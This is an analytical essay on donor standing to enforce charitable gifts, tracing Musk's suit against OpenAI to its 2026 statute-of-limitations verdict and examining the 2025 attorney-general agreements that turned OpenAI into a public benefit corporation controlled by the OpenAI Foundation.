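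The rule protects charities from having to spend their donations on lawyers. Without it, a charity with thousands of donors could face thousands of plaintiffs, often wanting different things. An attorney general can consider the public interest and settle on one position. Donors also get a tax deduction for giving the money up, and someone who can keep suing over how a charity spends a gift has arguably not given it up entirely.

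Attorneys general, however, have small charity staffs and many charities to watch, so they often learn of a problem only when someone complains. They are also politicians, mostly elected, who may not want to sue a popular hospital or a large local employer. When the attorney general declined to act in *Holt*, the 1964 case about the osteopathic college, the court let the three dissenting trustees sue instead, because Justice Traynor saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". He worried about "harassing litigation", but mainly from the general public. He also wrote, though the result did not depend on it, that donors who had directed their money to a certain use had an interest in the trust.

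### Three donors who went to court

Courts have since disagreed about whether such a donor can sue. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the foundation had given the university matching grants of up to $250,000 for scholarships in medical fields, and the university had used them for nursing students. After the university closed its nursing school, the foundation sued, alleging that the money had ended up in general funds. The Supreme Court of Connecticut held that only the attorney general could enforce the restriction, because the foundation had not reserved a right to do so when it made the gift.

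A New York appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had pledged $10 million to a hospital in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment center. After his death, the hospital decided to sell the center's building, and it emerged that the hospital had been moving money from the center's endowment into its general funds. The attorney general negotiated a settlement, but Smithers's widow, acting for his estate, thought it was too lenient and sued. The court allowed her suit, partly because it considered a donor better placed than a public official to watch over the terms of a gift.

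California's main case is *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery, and the money was to go to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's terms. The donor alleged that UCLA took the money and never appointed anyone qualified. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could sue. The state appeals court held that the attorney general's power did not "in this type of case" stop a donor from enforcing a trust it had created.

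The two donors who won standing had stronger facts than Herzog in some respects. The *L.B.* donor had specified in advance what would happen if UCLA failed, and the attorney general in *Smithers* had already accepted a deal that the estate considered inadequate. But the judges also disagreed about whether a donor keeps any interest in a completed gift. All three donors had written terms stating what the money was for, while Musk had to prove that his gifts had such terms.

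### What Musk gave and what he says he was promised

Published figures for Musk's gifts range from $38 million to $45 million, and the lowest has the best support. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California put the total at about $38 million, citing exhibits, in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 15, 2026. That total included $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so is equivalent to five of the $5 million quarterly payments Musk made in 2016 and 2017.

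The same judge had referred to his "undisputed $44+ million donations", a figure Musk had used in his original complaint, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She did not explain the difference in either order. Fortune (2025) reported around $45 million, and OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If OpenAI's nonprofit received $130.5 million in total, other donors gave between $86 million and $93 million, or about two-thirds of the money. None of them joined the suit as a donor. Musk's fellow plaintiffs were his own AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had also worked for Musk.

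Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" with him. He dropped that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court on August 5. He pieced together the agreement's terms from messages he had exchanged with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the co-founders he sued. The judge noted in the 2025 order that "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists".

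In 2015, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years. Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. Musk also relied on a June 2015 email in which Altman set out a plan for a nonprofit. Musk had replied, "Agree on all."

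The most explicit exchange came in September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. Musk wrote, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis. Musk took these exchanges to place two conditions on his gifts, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source.

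### From twenty-six claims to two

By November 2024 the federal complaint contained 26 claims, many of them about competition between AI companies. That month Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business until trial. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win and that waiting for trial would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair.

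Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 because she considered it "a toss-up" whether Musk's messages had created a trust or a contract. But she wrote that if there was a trust, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm". She offered an early trial on that claim alone.

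In the same order, the court also ruled on standing. It allowed Musk, at least for the time being, to sue as a settlor over his own gifts. He and Zilis could not sue under California's law against self-dealing by charity directors, because they no longer held any position at OpenAI. That law also allows suits by a relator, a private person authorized by the attorney general, but Musk and Zilis had asked for that status and received no answer. The court also dismissed the claims Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out during the dispute over remedies. Musk therefore went to trial as an individual donor, although he wanted any money the defendants paid to go to the nonprofit.

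Some readers of the March 2025 order thought even Musk's standing as a donor was still in doubt. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes a commentator who wrote that the judge had found it "uncertain at this preliminary stage". This caution was fair, because she had ruled on standing only for the purposes of the motion, in a footnote. She had a chance to explain her reasoning after October 2025, when OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute.

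Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order started from *Holt*, which had brought the Restatement into California law. The current edition, from 2012, lets settlors enforce a charitable trust, and California courts regularly consult it. OpenAI objected that *Holt* had relied on the older edition, which excluded settlors, and that no California court had adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers thought the case law plainly favored Musk, but it is less settled than she suggested. The donor in *L.B.* gave under written terms that specified where the money would go next, and a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind California courts.

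The judge also had to decide whether Musk had standing over gifts he made through intermediaries. He gave partly through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction at once and then recommends which charities should get the money, but the fund's sponsor owns it and does not have to follow the advice. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any legal interest before the money reached it. The judge held that he still had standing because he had advised the gifts and the sponsors had carried them out. Otherwise, she wrote, a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce. This is a sensible result for donors, but she did not explain why Musk, rather than the sponsor that owned the money, counted as the settlor.

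OpenAI's Delaware incorporation did not help it on standing either. Gonzalez Rogers applied a California statute because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets there and had its main office and activities there. She did not say which state's law determines how a charity may use earlier gifts after it amends its purpose.

Four claims against OpenAI survived: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). So did a claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of duty. Musk had already given up his claim for breach of an implied contract in favor of unjust enrichment, so no jury would decide whether there had been a founding agreement in the contractual sense. He dropped both fraud claims on April 25, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment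 claims against OpenAI when the trial began two days later.

In March, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that OpenAI's witnesses could tell the jury that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that neither had objected to the restructuring (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about the decision. Musk had asked for this exclusion, though in 2024, before the attorneys general had decided, he had cited their lack of approval as a reason to stop the conversion.

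The judge admitted evidence about xAI because it bore on Musk's credibility and financial motives. She also allowed Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, to testify that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. She noted that the issue was not whether she agreed with him.

### The claim, premise by premise

Musk needed to show that his gifts had created a trust, that its terms covered OpenAI's corporate form, that OpenAI had broken those terms, and that he had sued in time. OpenAI contested all four points.

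A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a sign that the giver intended to create a trust. A gift for a specific purpose can create one, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Musk answered that his emails and texts set the conditions. In January the judge had found enough evidence for a trial on this point. She compared his alleged conditions to the condition on a gift made to a research hospital "to support medical research", which can create a trust even though the hospital already does research.

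Comparing Musk's donations to a hospital gift for medical research favors Musk. Such a gift restricts how the hospital can spend the money, whereas the messages from 2015 mostly record two founders agreeing on what their organization would be like. The September 2017 ultimatum is much closer to a condition, since Musk tied future money to the nonprofit structure and Altman and Brockman replied with assurances. But Musk had stopped his quarterly payments by about then. After he left the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million more, all of it for rent. The clearest terms therefore cover only about a quarter of what he gave.

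Musk might have had a stronger basis for his claim in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. Under the California cases, a charity's stated purposes bind its assets whatever its donors said. But those purposes belong to the public, and the attorney general normally enforces them.

Even if there was a trust, its terms may not have covered corporate form. Altman and OpenAI maintained that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They also argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. By 2017 all the founders thought that donations would not cover the cost of building AGI. The others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate, and Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and left.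 According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity.

This evidence weakens Musk's case, because a donor who regarded the nonprofit form as a condition of his gifts would probably not have offered to merge the organization into a car company. It is not conclusive, however. The judge noted in January that Musk had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI stay a "philanthropic endeavor", and founders can discuss changing an arrangement without any one of them gaining the right to change it alone. The open-source condition has a separate problem, because OpenAI's certificate promised open-sourcing only "when applicable", and Musk was co-chair of the organization that adopted those words.

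To show a breach, Musk's lawyers pointed to what OpenAI did after he left. In 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new capped-profit company. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI had set the profit cap so high that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder. Its first agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year license to sell one model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. Microsoft invested $13 billion in all. Brockman's stake grew to be worth about $30 billion, and Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies that later made deals with OpenAI.

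OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit still existed and owned a share of the business worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. That does not fully answer Musk's narrower complaint that he donated money for an open, noncommercial product and it was used to build a closed, commercial one. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had raised the same complaint in a March 2018 email. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and doubted that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

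Brockman's private notes from November 2017 were the evidence most embarrassing to OpenAI. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) After meeting Musk, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

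The notes bear most directly on the legal question of whether Brockman and Altman deceived Musk, but Musk had dropped his fraud claims. They are weaker evidence of a breach of trust, because in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, which was not what Brockman had described. The notes matter more to the moral question, because they show that at least one founder recognized at the time that Musk was giving money on an understanding, and that the founders owed him honesty about whether they still shared it.

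The last premise concerned timing. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years. Musk sued on August 5, 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts before August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit.

| Date | What Musk received or said |
|---|---|
| 2017 | By his own later testimony, began to suspect that he was "being swindled" |
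| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company; he did not reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sent him the draft announcement; he later asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit |
| September 2020 | Wrote publicly that an exclusive license for Microsoft "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
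| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have seen how far it had gone until the last of these deals. Some evidence supported him. In 2019 Altman told him that investors were clear that they should "never expect a profit", and Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property had moved. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the for-profit company since it began, and that the nonprofit had spent his donations years before. The judge twice declined to decide the question herself, because the answer depended on whose account of the facts was right.

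Musk's position was still difficult. In September 2020 he had already complained that OpenAI was neither open nor independent, which is most of what he later sued over. At best, he learned from the later deals that the problem was bigger than he had thought.

### The verdict of May 18, 2026

After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion. She adopted its finding and dismissed the case from the bench, including the claim against Microsoft. She said, "I think there is a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding."

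The claim against Microsoft failed, though reports differ slightly on how. Law360 wrote that the jurors did not need to decide it, while the Daily Journal wrote that they found for Microsoft on the same ground, that Musk had sued too late.

The verdict came quickly, interrupting a hearing on remedies. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour about the $134 billion of OpenAI's value that he traced to Musk, more than 3,500 times what Musk had given. Musk had asked the court to make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman, and to undo the for-profit structure.

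Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, said it was "substantive" because it showed that Musk had held back his claims until he could use them against a competitor. Savitt is right that the jury had to decide what Musk knew and when, and it rejected Musk's account. But the jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time. They did not find that he had delayed in order to hurt a competitor, or consider OpenAI's separate defense that his own conduct, such as trying to hire away its staff, should bar him from relief.

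The court also made no finding on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether such a trust required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit, or whether anyone had breached it. The finding that the claims were late does not establish whether they had merit, although Law360 reported that the jury had "cleared" the defendants. Later donors can cite the judge's rulings on standing and donor-advised funds as one court's view, but the verdict did not address what OpenAI owed its donors. The judge had reserved a second group of claims for a later phase, including Musk's and xAI's antitrust allegations and OpenAI's counterclaims for unfair competition.

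On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Law360 reported. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a decision in the appeal or of a successful motion to reopen the case. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had met the three-year deadline to sue was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's factual findings. Musk would have a better chance if he showed that the judge had applied the wrong legal test for when the three years began.

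The three-year limit is a particular problem for donors when a mission changes gradually. A donor who sued OpenAI in 2019 would have met the deadline but had a much weaker case, because the nonprofit was still firmly in control and OpenAI could describe the new company as a way to pay for its mission. By December 2024, when OpenAI announced its plan to end nonprofit control, a donor could describe a serious breach but might have known about the earlier changes for more than three years. A later breach can start a new period, but the donor has to show that it was distinct from earlier ones. Attorneys general have more time to sue over a charitable trust (ten years in California), which is another reason their decisions matter more than donors' do.

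### Proposals to widen donors' right to sue

Reformers have tried to give donors a clearer right to sue. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most states have adopted in some form, lets the settlor of a charitable trust (the person who created it) enforce it. The 2012 Restatement has the same rule and justifies it by "society's interest in honoring reasonable expectations of settlors and the donor public". Both apply to trusts, but most donations go to charitable corporations without any trust document, so a donor still has to persuade a court that a trust exists, as Musk tried to do. A 2023 Kansas law went further and lets endowment donors sue when a charity violates the written restrictions on their gifts.

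A large donor can get much of this protection without a new law. Under the Restatement, expressly reserving the power to advise or control the trustee gives a donor standing. One paragraph in a gift agreement could have spared Musk the dispute over standing, and another could have said whether OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit. The case for reform is stronger for small donors, who cannot negotiate such terms, but reform would probably help them least because they rarely restrict their gifts. OpenAI's other donors would face this obstacle if they sued today, and those who gave in the early years would also face the deadline.

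Opponents of wider standing can cite Musk as the kind of plaintiff they worry about. He founded xAI, a direct competitor, in March 2023, sued OpenAI the following year, and in February 2025 led a group that offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. During the trial, with the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the "entire trial is a gigantic irony", because Musk was building a for-profit AI company himself. A donor with such a motive may still be right about the charity, and may be the only one who can afford to prove it. Musk's case put OpenAI through years of litigation, but it also made public Brockman's notes and the details of the 2019 transfer, which other donors and the public probably would not have seen otherwise.

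Legislators could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring that any money recovered go to the charity, as Musk eventually requested. They could also start the time limit for suing only when a charity formally tells its donors about a change of purpose or control. Charities would then have a reason to announce such changes plainly, and courts would not have to work out years later what a donor must have understood from a draft press release.

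## What the attorneys general required when OpenAI restructured

In late October 2025, six months before Musk's case went to trial, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. They were the two officials with the clearest right to sue over OpenAI's charitable purpose. No court ruled on the deal or applied cy pres, so what the charity kept depended on negotiation. Investors got a company without a profit cap, and the nonprofit got shares in that company and certain powers over it. Those may or may not make up for the constraints the nonprofit lost.

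### Two corporations in place of one chain of command

Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business through an entity it wholly owned. One board ran everything, and its duty was to the mission. The new structure has two corporations with separate boards. OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, runs the business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds stock in OpenAI Group.

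The Foundation has two kinds of stock. Its ordinary shares made up about 26% of the company at closing and were worth about $130 billion. OpenAI said Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares. While it holds these, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It could therefore sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and apparently keep control.

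Other shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not for Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, the PBC's certificate lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If voting power is proportional to ordinary shares and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for removal.

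The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases its models. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the PBC's board meetings as an observer but is not a director there.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Delaware and California reached separate agreements with OpenAI on largely the same terms. Not for Private Gain counts 20 concessions in them. California's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

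The most important concession requires OpenAI's directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without weighing shareholders' financial interests as a PBC's directors normally do. A director who sincerely believes that humanity gains from having a powerful model sooner can still vote to release it. For that reason, Not for Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to demand written records, made at the time, of how the safety committee reached its decisions.

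On decisions outside safety, directors must still balance the mission against other interests. The coalition gives lobbying as an example of a decision where commercial interests could conflict with the mission. In a letter to the attorneys general that May (Not For Private Gain, 2025), it had asked for the PBC's certificate to put the mission and the Charter above every other interest in all decisions, as the old operating agreement had. It argued that the power to appoint directors would not be enough, because if the nonprofit fired directors who put profit first, their replacements would have the same duty to balance and might make the same choice. The final terms resolve this objection only for safety decisions.

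The same letter noted that in no reported case had shareholders used their right to enforce a PBC's public benefit since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier. As a large shareholder, the Foundation could now bring the first such case, but most of the people deciding whether to sue the company would also be its directors.

The safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee already had this power. California's memorandum states that it "has and will continue to have" the power, and UNB reported that Kolter described the agreements as confirming it. But the states got OpenAI to protect the power better. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters, and California must receive advance notice of any material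 change to the committee's authority. A September 2024 board resolution details the committee's powers, but it was still not public when Not for Private Gain assessed the deal in November 2025.

OpenAI's Charter was also part of the bargain. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". California's terms require the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. That may be why the text stayed on OpenAI's website in 2026 after Altman's new principles left out the promise to stop competing. Not for Private Gain welcomed this as a renewal of that promise, but pointed out that the promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

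The PBC must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior executives must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter. The PBC must give the Foundation the technology and staff help it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Some terms serve the state's own interests, such as the first commitment on California's list, which keeps both headquarters in California.

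### Changing the terms later

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote for directors. Before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control, or to a serious cut in its own Class N rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so stopping a change would take persuasion or a lawsuit. Twenty-one days is a short time to prepare either, given that Delaware's review of the 2025 restructuring lasted more than a year.

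Critics thought the California deal was "full of holes", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). One weakness is that the terms do little to restrict the Foundation itself. The 21-day rule covers the PBC's mission but not the Foundation's. The memorandum provides only that the mission in the nonprofit's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the wording on a single date. The board may also choose to give up the Foundation's Class N shares.

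Both steps would still be subject to some supervision. The Delaware Department of Justice secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and the directors still owe duties to the charity's purpose. But Delaware's courts have not settled whether a board can amend that purpose to free assets acquired under the old one. *Oberly* left that question open, and the settlement's terms do not resolve it.

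The memorandum has no end date, and either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, but a future attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it without consulting anyone else.

### Directors who supervise themselves

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance", which makes some sense, since directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. But the same seven people appoint the PBC's board, serve on it and decide whether to dismiss it. They also have a different duty depending on which board is meeting.

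Not for Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors could keep their roles at the Foundation and the company separate. It argued that if most directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over board appointments would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off Musk's takeover bid. The states' remedy was annual training on the directors' separate duties, provided partly by the PBC's own chief compliance officer.

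The attorneys general also required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and is only an observer on the PBC's board. Not for Private Gain had listed five signs of good faith to look for, and the appointment fits one of them, a new independent director with relevant expertise. Foundation-only directors are still a small minority.

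### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

OpenAI argues that the restructuring left the charity richer and still in control. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it would have waited until investors had reached their caps, which might never have happened. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary of a company event that week, two executives stressed that the nonprofit could start using its resources immediately. OpenAI had also argued in May 2025 that capping profits made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors.

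The stake grew during the negotiations. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain calculates as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

Critics compare the stake with what the nonprofit already had, which was about 2% of the equity, according to a 2023 report, and all profits above the investors' caps. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interest in a company worth over $500 billion, and he likened the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged the attorneys general to reject a stake of $100 billion.

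Which side is right depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes and how high the caps were. OpenAI has not published the caps in full. Suppose the caps let investors take the first $250 billion, which is roughly the lowest figure consistent with the evidence in the Musk case. This ignores the nonprofit's 2%.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
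|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $340 billion | $90 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit more than the new one once profits passed about $340 billion. The true threshold was probably higher, because later investors also had claims. If the caps came to $1 trillion, the threshold would be about $1.35 trillion. The new terms give the nonprofit more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but much less if it makes the vast profits its founders said AGI could bring, which is the case the cap was meant for.

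A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, restores part of that claim. The Foundation gets those shares if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year, and would make the company worth around $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not for Private Gain could not judge the deal as a whole in 2025 because OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), later reported from a tax filing that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. If those rights are the warrant, the equity and the warrant together were worth about 31% of the company.

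Delaware's attorney general hired separate lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, and California's made consent depend on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, so neither simply accepted OpenAI's calculations. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's announcement contains an estimate of what the above-cap profits were worth, so outsiders cannot use them to check the price.

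Even a generous price could replace only part of what the cap did. The cap would have sent extreme profits to the public, and a large shareholding can do some of that. But the cap also gave the company less reason to chase such profits, whereas the shareholding gives the charity a reason to want them. OpenAI presents this as "aligning long-term incentives". Not for Private Gain warns that the warrant could push the safety committee toward speed. By OpenAI's description, the warrant's payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, which rewards lasting value more than haste. Still, committee members who halt a major product may cost their own charity billions.

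### What the Foundation has done since

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave away about $41 million that year. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, pointed out that much of its wealth exists only on paper. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition critical of the restructuring, asked in the article whether the nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

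When the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience but gave no date for spending it. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) set out the first steps in March 2026. The Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences and for reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health (Fortune, 2026). It has moved at about the promised pace. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

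*$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the pledge far too small because it is only 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion endowment. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. In the foundation's defense, it had almost no money or staff until recently, and it must sell its shares before it can spend the proceeds.

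Where the money goes matters more for the original purpose. The AI resilience program is close to that purpose. Other projects, such as public health data and forecasts for small farmers, are good uses of AI but have little to do with how anyone builds AGI. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That partly answers Not for Private Gain's fear that the Foundation would pay for programs that bring ChatGPT new customers.

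There is less public evidence about the Foundation's other job, supervising the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI expanded safety testing of the model and paused some internal work because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This shows that safety concerns can slow a release, but it would test the committee's power only if the committee had insisted on the decision, which Axios describes as the company's. A month later, Not For Private Gain (2026) still wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

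### The Blue Cross precedent

California had already seen a large charity, the nonprofit health insurer Blue Cross of California, exchange its business for money. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about 20% of the shares to the public for more than $500 million. Because the nonprofit kept the other 80%, state regulators at first required no payment to charity. Legislators and consumer groups objected. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, the full value of its charitable assets, more than $3 billion, went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The HealthCare Foundation held the WellPoint stock, sold it over several years and gave 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment.

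Blue Cross and OpenAI both began as nonprofits, set up a for-profit subsidiary and later gave up more of the business, and in both cases outside pressure raised what the charity received. The Blue Cross foundations received the value of about 80% of the company, compared with 26% for OpenAI's foundation. Outside investment explains part of the gap. Blue Cross had sold only a fifth of its business to outsiders, while OpenAI's investors had put in tens of billions of dollars and already had claims on the profits.

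OpenAI's nonprofit kept more control than the Blue Cross foundations, which had to sell down their shares and did not keep control of the insurer. Losing control mattered less for a health plan, because other companies could insure its customers and the foundations could spend the money on Californians' health. OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to influence how one technology gets built, and it could not have gained the same influence through grants if it had sold control of a leading developer. The attorneys general were therefore right not to settle for money alone, as OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have required.

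### What donors and employees got

Donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit $130.5 million, and at the end of 2025 it held almost 1,300 times that amount. A donor who gave to do as much good as possible could be delighted, but one who gave because of a particular constraint would have to check what happened to that constraint.

| What the donor wanted | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Safety ahead of profit | In the PBC's certificate, for safety and security decisions only |
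| Nonprofit control | Power over directors and releases, but no longer over daily management |
| A cap on investors' profits | Gone; the nonprofit holds shares and a warrant instead |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Gone, apart from the powers above |
| The promise to stop competing | Published in the Charter, but not in the certificate |
| Open-sourcing | Not among California's terms |

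Not for Private Gain called the loss of nonprofit control over AGI itself "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created its commercial arm in 2019 to pay for that goal. Overall, it judged the outcome much better than the first plan but still contrary to the mission, which fits the table. The settlement keeps the constraint that bears most directly on catastrophe and gives up those that limited investors' profits.

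Donors had no part in the deal between OpenAI and the attorneys general. The only parties to California's memorandum are the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit with its subsidiaries. Delaware's attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, whom her office took to be "all of humanity". Neither official was acting for donors specifically. If OpenAI broke the terms, a donor could complain to the attorney general, as before. The memorandum leaves open the parties' rights in other lawsuits, so it does not resolve whether any individual gift carried a condition.

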